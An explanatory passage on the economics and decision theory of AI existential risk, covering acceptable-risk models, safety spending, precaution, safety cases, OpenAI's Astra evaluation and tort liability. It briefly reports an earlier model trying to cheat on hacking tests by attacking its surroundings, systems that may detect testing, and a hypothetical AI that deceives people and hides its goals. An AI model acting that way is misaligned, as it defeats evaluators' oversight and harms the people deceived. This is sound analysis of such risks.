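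Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same. If AI lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because the model includes the extra years that all later generations would enjoy.

These limits compare using AI now with never using it. A limit of 29% is no reason to accept a 29% risk if a few years of research could reduce it to 5%, and Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post, adds pauses to his model and, after a correction to its code in August 2025, finds that a pause is the best choice in some cases. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many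 people consider extinction worse, and counting it as worse would lower the limits.

### How much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks what they should pay to make it safer. If s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

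Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years divided by one year's consumption. It is about 180 if US regulators' figure of $10 million is right. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the formula gives 1.8%, which Jones considers a low estimate.

In Jones's full model, the baseline extinction risk is 1% at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even if future generations are given no weight. The figure falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. It rises to 29.5% if future generations are given modest weight. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right amount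 is much larger than anything being spent now.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, in which the risk ranged from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. If the other baseline assumptions hold, spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 0.24%. The superforecasters' 2022 median for AI-caused extinction by 2050 was 0.03%, and at that risk optimal spending in this model would be zero. If spending were a fifth as effective as Jones assumes, the optimum would be zero even at a risk of 1%.

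### Gradual adoption

AI can be used in some parts of the economy and not in others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which it does more harm than good, and some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. In the model, each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

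If both technologies suit a sector equally well, it should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g₀) + (D − 1) × N / (ρ − g₁)].

The left side is the immediate gain, where N and O are the output of the new and old technologies. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is its yearly arrival rate if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the total loss if the sector can't switch back. D is the yearly harm as a multiple of the new technology's output, ρ is the discount rate, and g₀ and g₁ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

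Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability of disaster, double a survey median for existential risk, to include lesser harms. This probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. They set λ at 5%, η at 50%, ρ at 4% and the old technology's growth at 2%, and let harm range from one to five times output. Under the best policy, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

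Faster growth delays adoption because a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong. With 2.6% growth, a permanent harm that begins at $1 a year has a total discounted cost of $71. With 3.8% growth, the cost is $500. In sectors where the harm would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

The planner in this model is not averse to risk, so the reason to go slowly is the same as in Henry's road example. Private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman consider taxing its use, or temporarily banning it in the sectors where a disaster would do the most damage.

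Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people discover dangers mainly through use, they have a reason to try it early in a few sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman leave that possibility for later work. Gradual adoption protects people less against extinction than against ordinary disasters. In the model, sectors that keep the old technology escape the harm, but an AI system deployed in one sector could kill people in all of them.

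### Losses without a limit

Every calculation so far uses a finite loss. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), the economist Martin Weitzman described conditions under which the expected loss has no finite value, a result now called the dismal theorem.

Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 1 in 100 chance that it falls to a hundredth, and so on. With γ at 2, each outcome is about ten times as bad for well-being as the one before and a tenth as likely. Each therefore adds about the same amount to the expected loss, and the total grows without limit.

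Uncertainty about how widely a quantity varies can produce a tail this heavy. If the quantity follows a bell curve of known width, it has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of landing more than five standard deviations above its average. If an analyst has to estimate the width from ten observations, the chance rises to roughly 1 in 3,000, because the true curve might be much wider than the estimate. Weitzman showed that more data does not necessarily remove the problem, and that the tail can matter more than how heavily people discount the future.

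The economist William Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. In the example above, the total is finite if there is a worst possible loss. If the first step is a loss of about ten units and no loss could exceed a million, the expected loss would be about 6 units. Jones's models have such a maximum because they count death as zero well-being, which is a finite distance below its present level. With γ at 3, though, each step adds ten times as much as the one before, so the expected loss depends largely on the maximum chosen, as it can when losses follow a power law. Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

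An unlimited expected loss from AI would not automatically favour delaying it. If delay also carried a small chance of the same kind of catastrophe, both choices would have an unlimited expected loss, and comparing expected losses wouldn't show which was better. This is one reason to consider decision rules that don't require a single probability.

### What delay costs

Henry's forest is still there after a year of waiting, but some people die while waiting for better medicine. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Considering only people who already exist, he concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But in many of his models, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment,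 according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

Calculations of life expectancy can justify enormous risks. Someone with 40 years left, who would live another 1,000 if AI went well, would break even at a 96% chance of immediate death. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objects that such calculations assume away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and expects people to cite them loosely in favour of acceleration. The reply is that concern for existing people may be one part of a more plausible view. The paper's forum version acknowledges that it leaves out the perspective of someone who only wants to minimise existential risk.

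A rough count of lives gives a less extreme answer. About 60 million people die each year. If AI-aided medicine would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than 0.375 percentage points. That is about a thirteenth of the risk for someone who puts it at 5%, and almost all of it for someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38%. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay, while doubts that a year's research would make AI safer would weaken it.

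The people who decide when to deploy AGI may also gain more from speed than everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Better safety techniques might lead them to deploy sooner, so the total risk might not fall.

Delay can increase the risk of catastrophe if a less careful rival might launch first. Suppose a developer's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a year of testing would cut this to 2.5%. A rival's system has a 10% chance of causing one. If there is a 40% chance that the rival launches during that year, delay raises the total risk from 5% to 5.5%. In this example, delay reduces the risk only if the rival's chance of launching first is below one in three, or if an agreement stops the rival too.

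In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) treats a rival's progress as a deadline. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe but can't delay any stage of development by more than 12 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the regulator has 30 months in all. Without new safety knowledge, the final system would be 57 times too dangerous. Fixing this would take about 17 months even if all computing power went to safety research. If the research were much less productive than Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the cap and the deadline.

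One policy that can meet both starts with a period of pure safety research. The company then follows its original development path, which takes a smaller share of its computing power because the total has grown. In a version that works even if safety research is considerably less productive than assumed, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures depend on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

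Gan also separates the danger of running an existing model from the danger of training a stronger one. If running the current model carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each month, waiting a year to train its successor adds about a 1.2% chance. The training remains just as dangerous unless researchers use the year to make it safer.

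## Acting without an agreed probability

Two people who disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe can still agree on what to do. A policy that reduces the risk is usually worthwhile if the probability is above a certain threshold, so two people whose estimates are both above it can support the policy without settling which estimate is right. When the estimates fall on either side of the threshold, or when people distrust all of them, decision-makers can use rules based on a range of probabilities, a fixed limit on risk, or a burden of proof.

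### Decision thresholds

Suppose a policy costs c and removes a fraction f of a risk that has probability p and would cause a loss L. On average the policy pays for itself when p × f × L is greater than c, so the threshold is

p* = c / (f × L).

Suppose a government values avoiding a catastrophe at $10,000 trillion, very roughly a century of world output. Outside audits and emergency planning would cost $0.1 trillion and remove a tenth of the risk, so they are worth their cost if the risk exceeds 0.01%. A long moratorium on the most powerful systems would cost $100 trillion and remove half of the risk, so it is worth its cost if the risk exceeds 2%. One adviser puts the risk at 0.4%, about the superforecasters' 2022 figure for extinction by 2100, and another puts it at 10%, as Ord did for existential catastrophe. Both should support the audits and planning, but only the second should support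 the moratorium.

The answer depends on f as much as on p. If the audits removed only a thousandth of the risk, their threshold would be 1%, and the advisers would disagree about the audits too.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) applies this reasoning to biology. Scientific progress makes people richer and healthier, but it may also help someone cause a biological catastrophe. By the paper's calculation, the harm would cancel the benefits if such catastrophes killed an average of 0.16% of the population each year, equivalent to losing half of humanity every 320 years. Forecasts from the 2022 tournament imply 0.0021% for superforecasters and 0.0385% for domain experts. These differ by a factor of 18, but both are below the threshold, so science was still worth its risks on either forecast.

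For AI, the published thresholds vary with what each model assumes a policy can achieve. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even with the model's probabilities of doom set at 1%. In Jones's model of safety spending, it was best to spend nothing if the risk was below about 0.24%. The results differ partly because the planner's spending removes all of the risk, while Jones's removes at most half. *The Economics of p(doom)* treats 1% as consistent with Yann LeCun's views, but Grey and Segerie list his estimate as below 0.01%, and the result for 1% may not hold at that lower probability.

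### Ranges of probability

Someone who can't choose between 0.4% and 10% may keep the whole range. Philosophers and statisticians call such a range an imprecise probability, and they have proposed several rules for acting on one. The table applies two of these rules to the government's options. The expected cost, in trillions of dollars, is the price of the policy plus the average loss from the remaining risk.

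| Option | Expected cost if the risk is 0.4% | Expected cost if the risk is 10% | Worst-case rule | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 40 | 1,000 | | Rejected |
| Audits | 36 | 900 | | Allowed |
| Moratorium | 120 | 600 | Chosen | Allowed |

The worst-case rule, known as gamma-maximin, is to choose the option with the best expected result under its least favourable probability in the range. Here that is the moratorium, whose worst-case figure of 600 is lower than the other options' 900 and 1,000. Maximality rules out an option only if some other option is better under every probability in the range. It rules out doing nothing, because audits are better under every probability. Audits and the moratorium both remain, because neither is better than the other under every probability.

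With these figures, the worst-case rule means choosing the moratorium if the top of the range is above about 2.5% and the audits otherwise, so people will still argue about numbers, but about the highest reasonable estimate instead of the best one. The rule also doesn't account for how much the moratorium wastes if the risk is really 0.4%.

Maximality has the opposite fault, since it may leave a government with many permitted options and no way to choose between them. The government might even begin a moratorium and switch to audits a year later. Each choice is permitted, but together they could bring some of the moratorium's drawbacks and little of its benefit.

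### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation developed a more practical approach, robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a set of policies and run each through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, without first deciding how likely each future is. They look for the conditions in which a policy fails badly, change the policy to cope with them, and run the simulations again. Water agencies in the western United States have used the method to plan for droughts whose probability nobody can agree on.

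Analysts often score policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future. In the government's example, a fourth policy could begin with audits and impose the moratorium only if a specified warning appeared. Suppose the warning appears in time in 80% of cases if the risk is 10%, and appears as a false alarm in 10% of cases if the risk is 0.4%. The regrets, in trillions of dollars, are then:

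| Policy | Regret if the risk is 0.4% | Regret if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 4 | 400 |
| Audits | 0 | 300 |
| Moratorium | 84 | 0 |
| Audits, then a moratorium if warned | 8 | 60 |

The fourth policy is never the best but never very bad. Its advantage depends on the warning coming before onset. If the warning worked only 20% of the time, the regret at 10% would be about 240, and a cautious government might prefer to start the moratorium at once.

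Some work on AI has used similar reasoning. For example, Gan looked for a development policy that would hold up even if safety research was unproductive, and Jackson and colleagues proposed comparing safeguards across several risk models. But a water agency knows how a reservoir fills and empties and is unsure only about the rainfall, whereas a simulation for AI would rest on disputed guesses about how a policy affects the risk. A policy that did well in every simulated future could also still fail in one nobody had thought to include.

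### The argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), the writer Nassim Taleb and his co-authors argue that comparing costs and benefits is the wrong approach when a loss would be permanent and could spread to everyone. They apply this argument to genetically modified crops.

A bet that triples a gambler's money nine times in ten and takes all of it the tenth time has an average gain of 170% per round, so expected value favours playing every time. But only about 0.5% of gamblers would still have any money after 50 rounds. The average is high because those few would be extremely rich, which doesn't help the gamblers who lost everything. Humanity is like a single gambler, since it can't average its results with those of other humanities.

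Small risks of ruin also add up when people take them repeatedly, which was Cappelen and colleagues' objection to relying on oversight. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that if an action could cause global ruin, its supporters must show that it is safe, and scientific uncertainty counts against going ahead. They don't apply this to more limited dangers, such as crossing a road, which risks one life, or a nuclear accident, whose damage they consider terrible but local.

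Critics object that nobody can show that anything has zero chance of ruin, so a rule that forbids any such chance would make every decision depend on the most far-fetched scenario. People could use the rule to demand both that medical research stop, because it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating an unstoppable disease, and that it continue, because it might prevent one. Restricting AI could likewise leave people without a technology that would have saved them from some other disaster, and the rule gives no way to weigh one remote chance of ruin against another.

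The accumulation argument also assumes that the risk stays about the same each time. If it starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves with every repetition, the total risk never exceeds 0.2%. A society that learned quickly enough from its early experiments could therefore keep experimenting indefinitely and probably survive.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent considers how strict a limit on such risks should be. One limit he discusses requires the yearly probability of catastrophe to be far below 10^−15. With 8 billion people alive, 10^−15 a year is equivalent to an average of eight deaths every million years. Kent grants that some kinds of cost-benefit analysis might find this limit too strict, partly because other unlikely outcomes could also do great harm. But he points out that a benefit can make a risk worth taking without making it negligible,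 and that people who defend an experiment shouldn't call such a risk negligible.

### Limits borrowed from other industries

Regulators in aviation and nuclear power set a maximum risk, and a designer has to show that the design stays below it. Any failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. No one could test an airliner for the three billion hours needed to show directly that it meets the airliner limit, so engineers calculate its risk from the failure rates of its components.

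These limits are hard to convert into one for AI. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death as the most that an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public. It has also treated an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. An AI system with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing everyone would just satisfy the limit for individuals. But if an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, the limit for large accidents implies a maximum of about 1 in 800 billion a year for one that kills 8 billion. The two maximums differ by a factor of 80 million because only the second depends on how many people die. Neither limit covers a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies.

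A limit on risk also requires an agreed way to measure it. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 law and the commitments developers made at a summit in Seoul all provide for assessments of large-scale risk but largely leave the method open. Two estimates of the risk from modified influenza could differ by a factor of more than ten million, so a company free to choose its method could meet almost any limit.

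Some treaties do not rely on numerical estimates of risk. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of "red lines" for AI to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, which treat certain dangers as intolerable regardless of how well people manage them. A red line has to refer to something inspectors can recognise. This is harder for AI because testers have to infer a system's ability to escape control, whereas a stockpile of nerve gas is fairly easy to define.

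### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument starts with a claim, such as "this model can't help a novice make a biological weapon", divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. The developer has to make the argument, and if it isn't convincing, the system isn't deployed. A regulator who is unsure whether the risk is 0.4% or 10% can therefore reject a weak case without deciding which estimate is right.

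Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But in 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the document as a formality. Companies that write a safety case for a product they want to sell may be tempted to do the same.

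*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. It uses "safe enough" to mean that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide what risk is acceptable. A safety case changes who has to persuade whom, but someone must still judge how persuasive the case has to be, and that may in effect be a judgement about probability.

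*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes several arguments a developer could make for a system's safety. The simplest is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe. If that is no longer credible, the developer can argue that existing controls would prevent the system from causing one, or that the system can be trusted not to cause one. These later arguments are harder to support with tests, particularly if the system can detect when it is being tested.

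### OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard

In August 2026, OpenAI had to give up an argument that a model was safe because it lacked a dangerous capability. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model whose dangerous capabilities reach the High level. If they reach the Critical level, the model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. For cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

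On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that its unreleased model Astra had done well enough in early tests that the company "cannot rule out" that it has reached the Critical level. OpenAI gave no probability, but it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and extended its monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

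The Hugging Face attack had already exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the attack and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. The company paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Its monitoring works similarly on a smaller scale. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity that set it off. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

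OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes some of the evidence. Testers gave the models hard hacking tasks and left them a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to get past its restrictions on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

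These results show a large improvement, but not how much risk remains. By the rule of three, even finding no cheating in 300 tasks would be consistent with a cheating rate of up to 1%. The framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI has to show that its safeguards meet this standard, and it also does most of the judging. An internal group recommends what is sufficient, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

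"Cannot rule out" works as a trigger because it refers to a specific ability that testers can look for. If it referred to extinction, the critics' objection to the ruin argument would apply, since nobody can rule extinction out. Because the trigger is narrow, it could miss a model that is dangerous in a way the framework doesn't list. People could also usually recover from a severe cyberattack, so the threshold indicates one possible route to an irreversible outcome but doesn't measure how probable that outcome is.

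### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because AI models gain unexpected abilities and are harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. Managers in charge of training would also be assessed on safety in their performance reviews.

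Giving each reviewer a veto makes a mistaken approval less likely, but reviewers who rely on the same tests and face the same deadline may all miss the same flaw.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover training by reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the guidelines far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, and wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

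In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require risk assessments before training and to let authorities block a release, which would move the final decision from the developer to a body with no product to sell.

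### Policies that help either way

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing public policy on these forecasts. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the existential risk is negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they emphasise resilience, which includes better cyberdefence, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Better cyberdefence, for example, is useful whether the attacker is a criminal or a runaway AI.

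They favour policies that are worthwhile even at the lowest estimate anyone defends. In the government's example, the audits would be worthwhile at 0.4%, but the moratorium would not. People who think the risk is high can reply that this gives the most optimistic forecaster a veto. If the risk is 10%, the audits alone would reduce it only to 9%, while the moratorium would halve it. Refusing to restrict AI until everyone agrees is also a bet that the probability is low, and people who never accepted that bet would share the consequences.

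Narayanan and Kapoor answer that restrictions could increase the danger. If only a few companies are allowed to build advanced AI, for example, a failure at one of them could do more damage, and fewer outsiders could study the technology or build defences. A moratorium might then remove much less than half of the risk, or even add to it, so the disagreement is about f as well as p.

### Liability for near misses

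Courts normally make companies pay for harm after it happens, which gives them a reason to be careful. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that this incentive fails for AI because most of the expected harm lies in disasters too large to compensate. A catastrophe short of extinction would bankrupt the developer, and extinction would leave no court to award damages. He therefore proposes punitive damages for near misses, so that developers pay in advance for uninsurable risks.

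Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. The victims could sue, but ordinary damages would cover only their injuries. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that the system also had the wrong goals and happened to reveal them early, when a more capable one might have waited until it could do far more harm.

In a simple version of the idea, the extra damages would be

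D = p × H / q,

where p is the probability that deploying the system would cause an uninsurable catastrophe, H is the harm from that catastrophe, and q is the chance that the system causes a near miss for which a court makes the developer pay. On average the developer then pays p × H, the full expected harm. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, H is $80,000 trillion. With p at 1 in 100 million and q at 20%, the damages are $4 billion, which a large company could pay. With p at 1 in a million they are $400 billion, and with p at 0.4% they are $1,600 trillion, several times the wealth of the entire world.

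The proposal still requires a probability, because a court would have to estimate p. But the court would do so after an incident, with evidence about a particular system and what might have happened next, much as nuclear regulators score a near miss. Developers and their insurers would also have to make their own estimates beforehand, and would lose money if they did so carelessly. Because a company can't lose more than it has, this incentive is weakest for the largest risks.

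Developers might also respond by preventing the near misses but leaving the underlying danger in place, for example by training a system to avoid only the kinds of misbehaviour that lead to lawsuits. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and proposes making the damages depend heavily on how much the measures that would have prevented an incident would also have reduced the chance of catastrophe. A developer would pay little extra if those measures would have left that chance unchanged.

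Some catastrophes might come without warning, leaving no near miss to punish. Weil acknowledges this limit in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, and adds that courts couldn't reasonably hold a leading company liable if its progress made rivals hurry and harm followed. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* rejects payment after the event as a remedy for existential harm. It calls for licensing and independent tests before deployment, with the legal power to block a deployment. Weil does propose one measure that would apply in advance. In a 2026 talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, he combined punitive damages with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. If no insurer would cover a model at a price its developer could afford, the developer couldn't lawfully deploy it.
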